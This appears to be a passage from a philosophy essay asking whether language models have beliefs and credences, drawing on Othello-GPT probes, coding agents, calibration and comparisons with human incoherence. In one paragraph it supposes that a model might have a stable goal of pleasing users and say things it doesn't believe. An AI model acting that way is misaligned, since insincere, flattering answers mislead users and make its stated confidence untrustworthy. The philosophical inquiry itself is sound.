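Goldstein and Levinstein think that the evidence for internal representations is strong, but that it is still an open question whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. One of their main examples of the evidence for representations is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Researchers could still use probes of its internal activity to classify each square as black, white or empty,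 with an error rate of only 1.7%.

A representation of a board isn't yet a belief, because nearly every account of belief also requires some connection with action. The best evidence of such a connection comes from coding agents, models that write and test software over many steps. They divide a goal into parts, make plans and revise the plans that fail. A natural explanation of this behaviour is that the agent believes there is an error in a certain file and wants to fix it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) think attributing beliefs and desires to models is attractive partly because it would let us explain what they do as we explain the behaviour of people and animals. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, points to work by Goldstein and Lederman that develops interpretationist ideas for language models.

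Goldstein and Levinstein describe several complications. A coding agent gets its goals from a user and usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Neither seems to rule out the agent having credences. An employee gets many goals from an employer and still has credences, and a woman with severe amnesia who can't remember this morning can still be fairly sure it is raining now.

They think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs and desires to the model. One possible answer is that each conversation involves a different agent, so a model that plays chess in one conversation and writes poetry in another needn't have the same goals in both. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it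 doesn't believe.

If each conversation has its own agent, a calibration test with thousands of questions in separate conversations combines the answers of thousands of agents, as if we had asked each question to a different person. Overconfidence across all the answers would not show that any one agent was overconfident. If instead there is one agent that tells users what they want to hear, its verbal confidence may be badly calibrated because the agent is insincere.

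### Which criteria would people fail?

The Linda experiment shows that people would fail a strict coherence criterion. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, proves that models which predict the next word are certain to give incoherent probabilities when asked about the world, which leaves them open to a Dutch book. This limits how rational such models can be, but incoherence can't show that they have no credences unless it shows the same about people. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid the problem by requiring only enough coherence to make talk of beliefs useful, and they think people have that much.

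People would also do badly if credences had to stay the same however we asked about them. Tversky and Kahneman's health survey showed how much people's answers can change when a question asks for numbers of people instead of percentages. People also couldn't meet a requirement that every report of confidence match a credence exactly.

Most people would pass the test of accuracy, because Herrmann and Levinstein apply it to subjects where we would expect knowledge. They compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unfamiliar language, where we would start with whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room and leave monetary policy for later. But the woman whose experiences come from a computer could fail even a test about rain and breakfast, and she still seems to have credences. Most people would also pass the test of use, since they regularly act on what they think is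 likely.

We don't know whether people would meet the uniformity requirement. The human brain might use different ways of marking statements as true for cities and for numbers. If neuroscientists discovered this, nobody would conclude that people had no beliefs about cities or numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations of truth at all. They describe uniformity as a practical requirement, because researchers would struggle to find beliefs that took a different form for every subject.

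So strict coherence and complete stability can't be conditions on having credences, any more than good calibration can. But people are incoherent and unstable only to a degree. Someone whose estimate of a risk changes when the question uses numbers of people instead of percentages will still usually take an umbrella when they expect rain, however the forecast is worded. If a model's confidence changed so much with the wording that it explained nothing the model did next, people's milder instability would be no reason to say that the model had credences.
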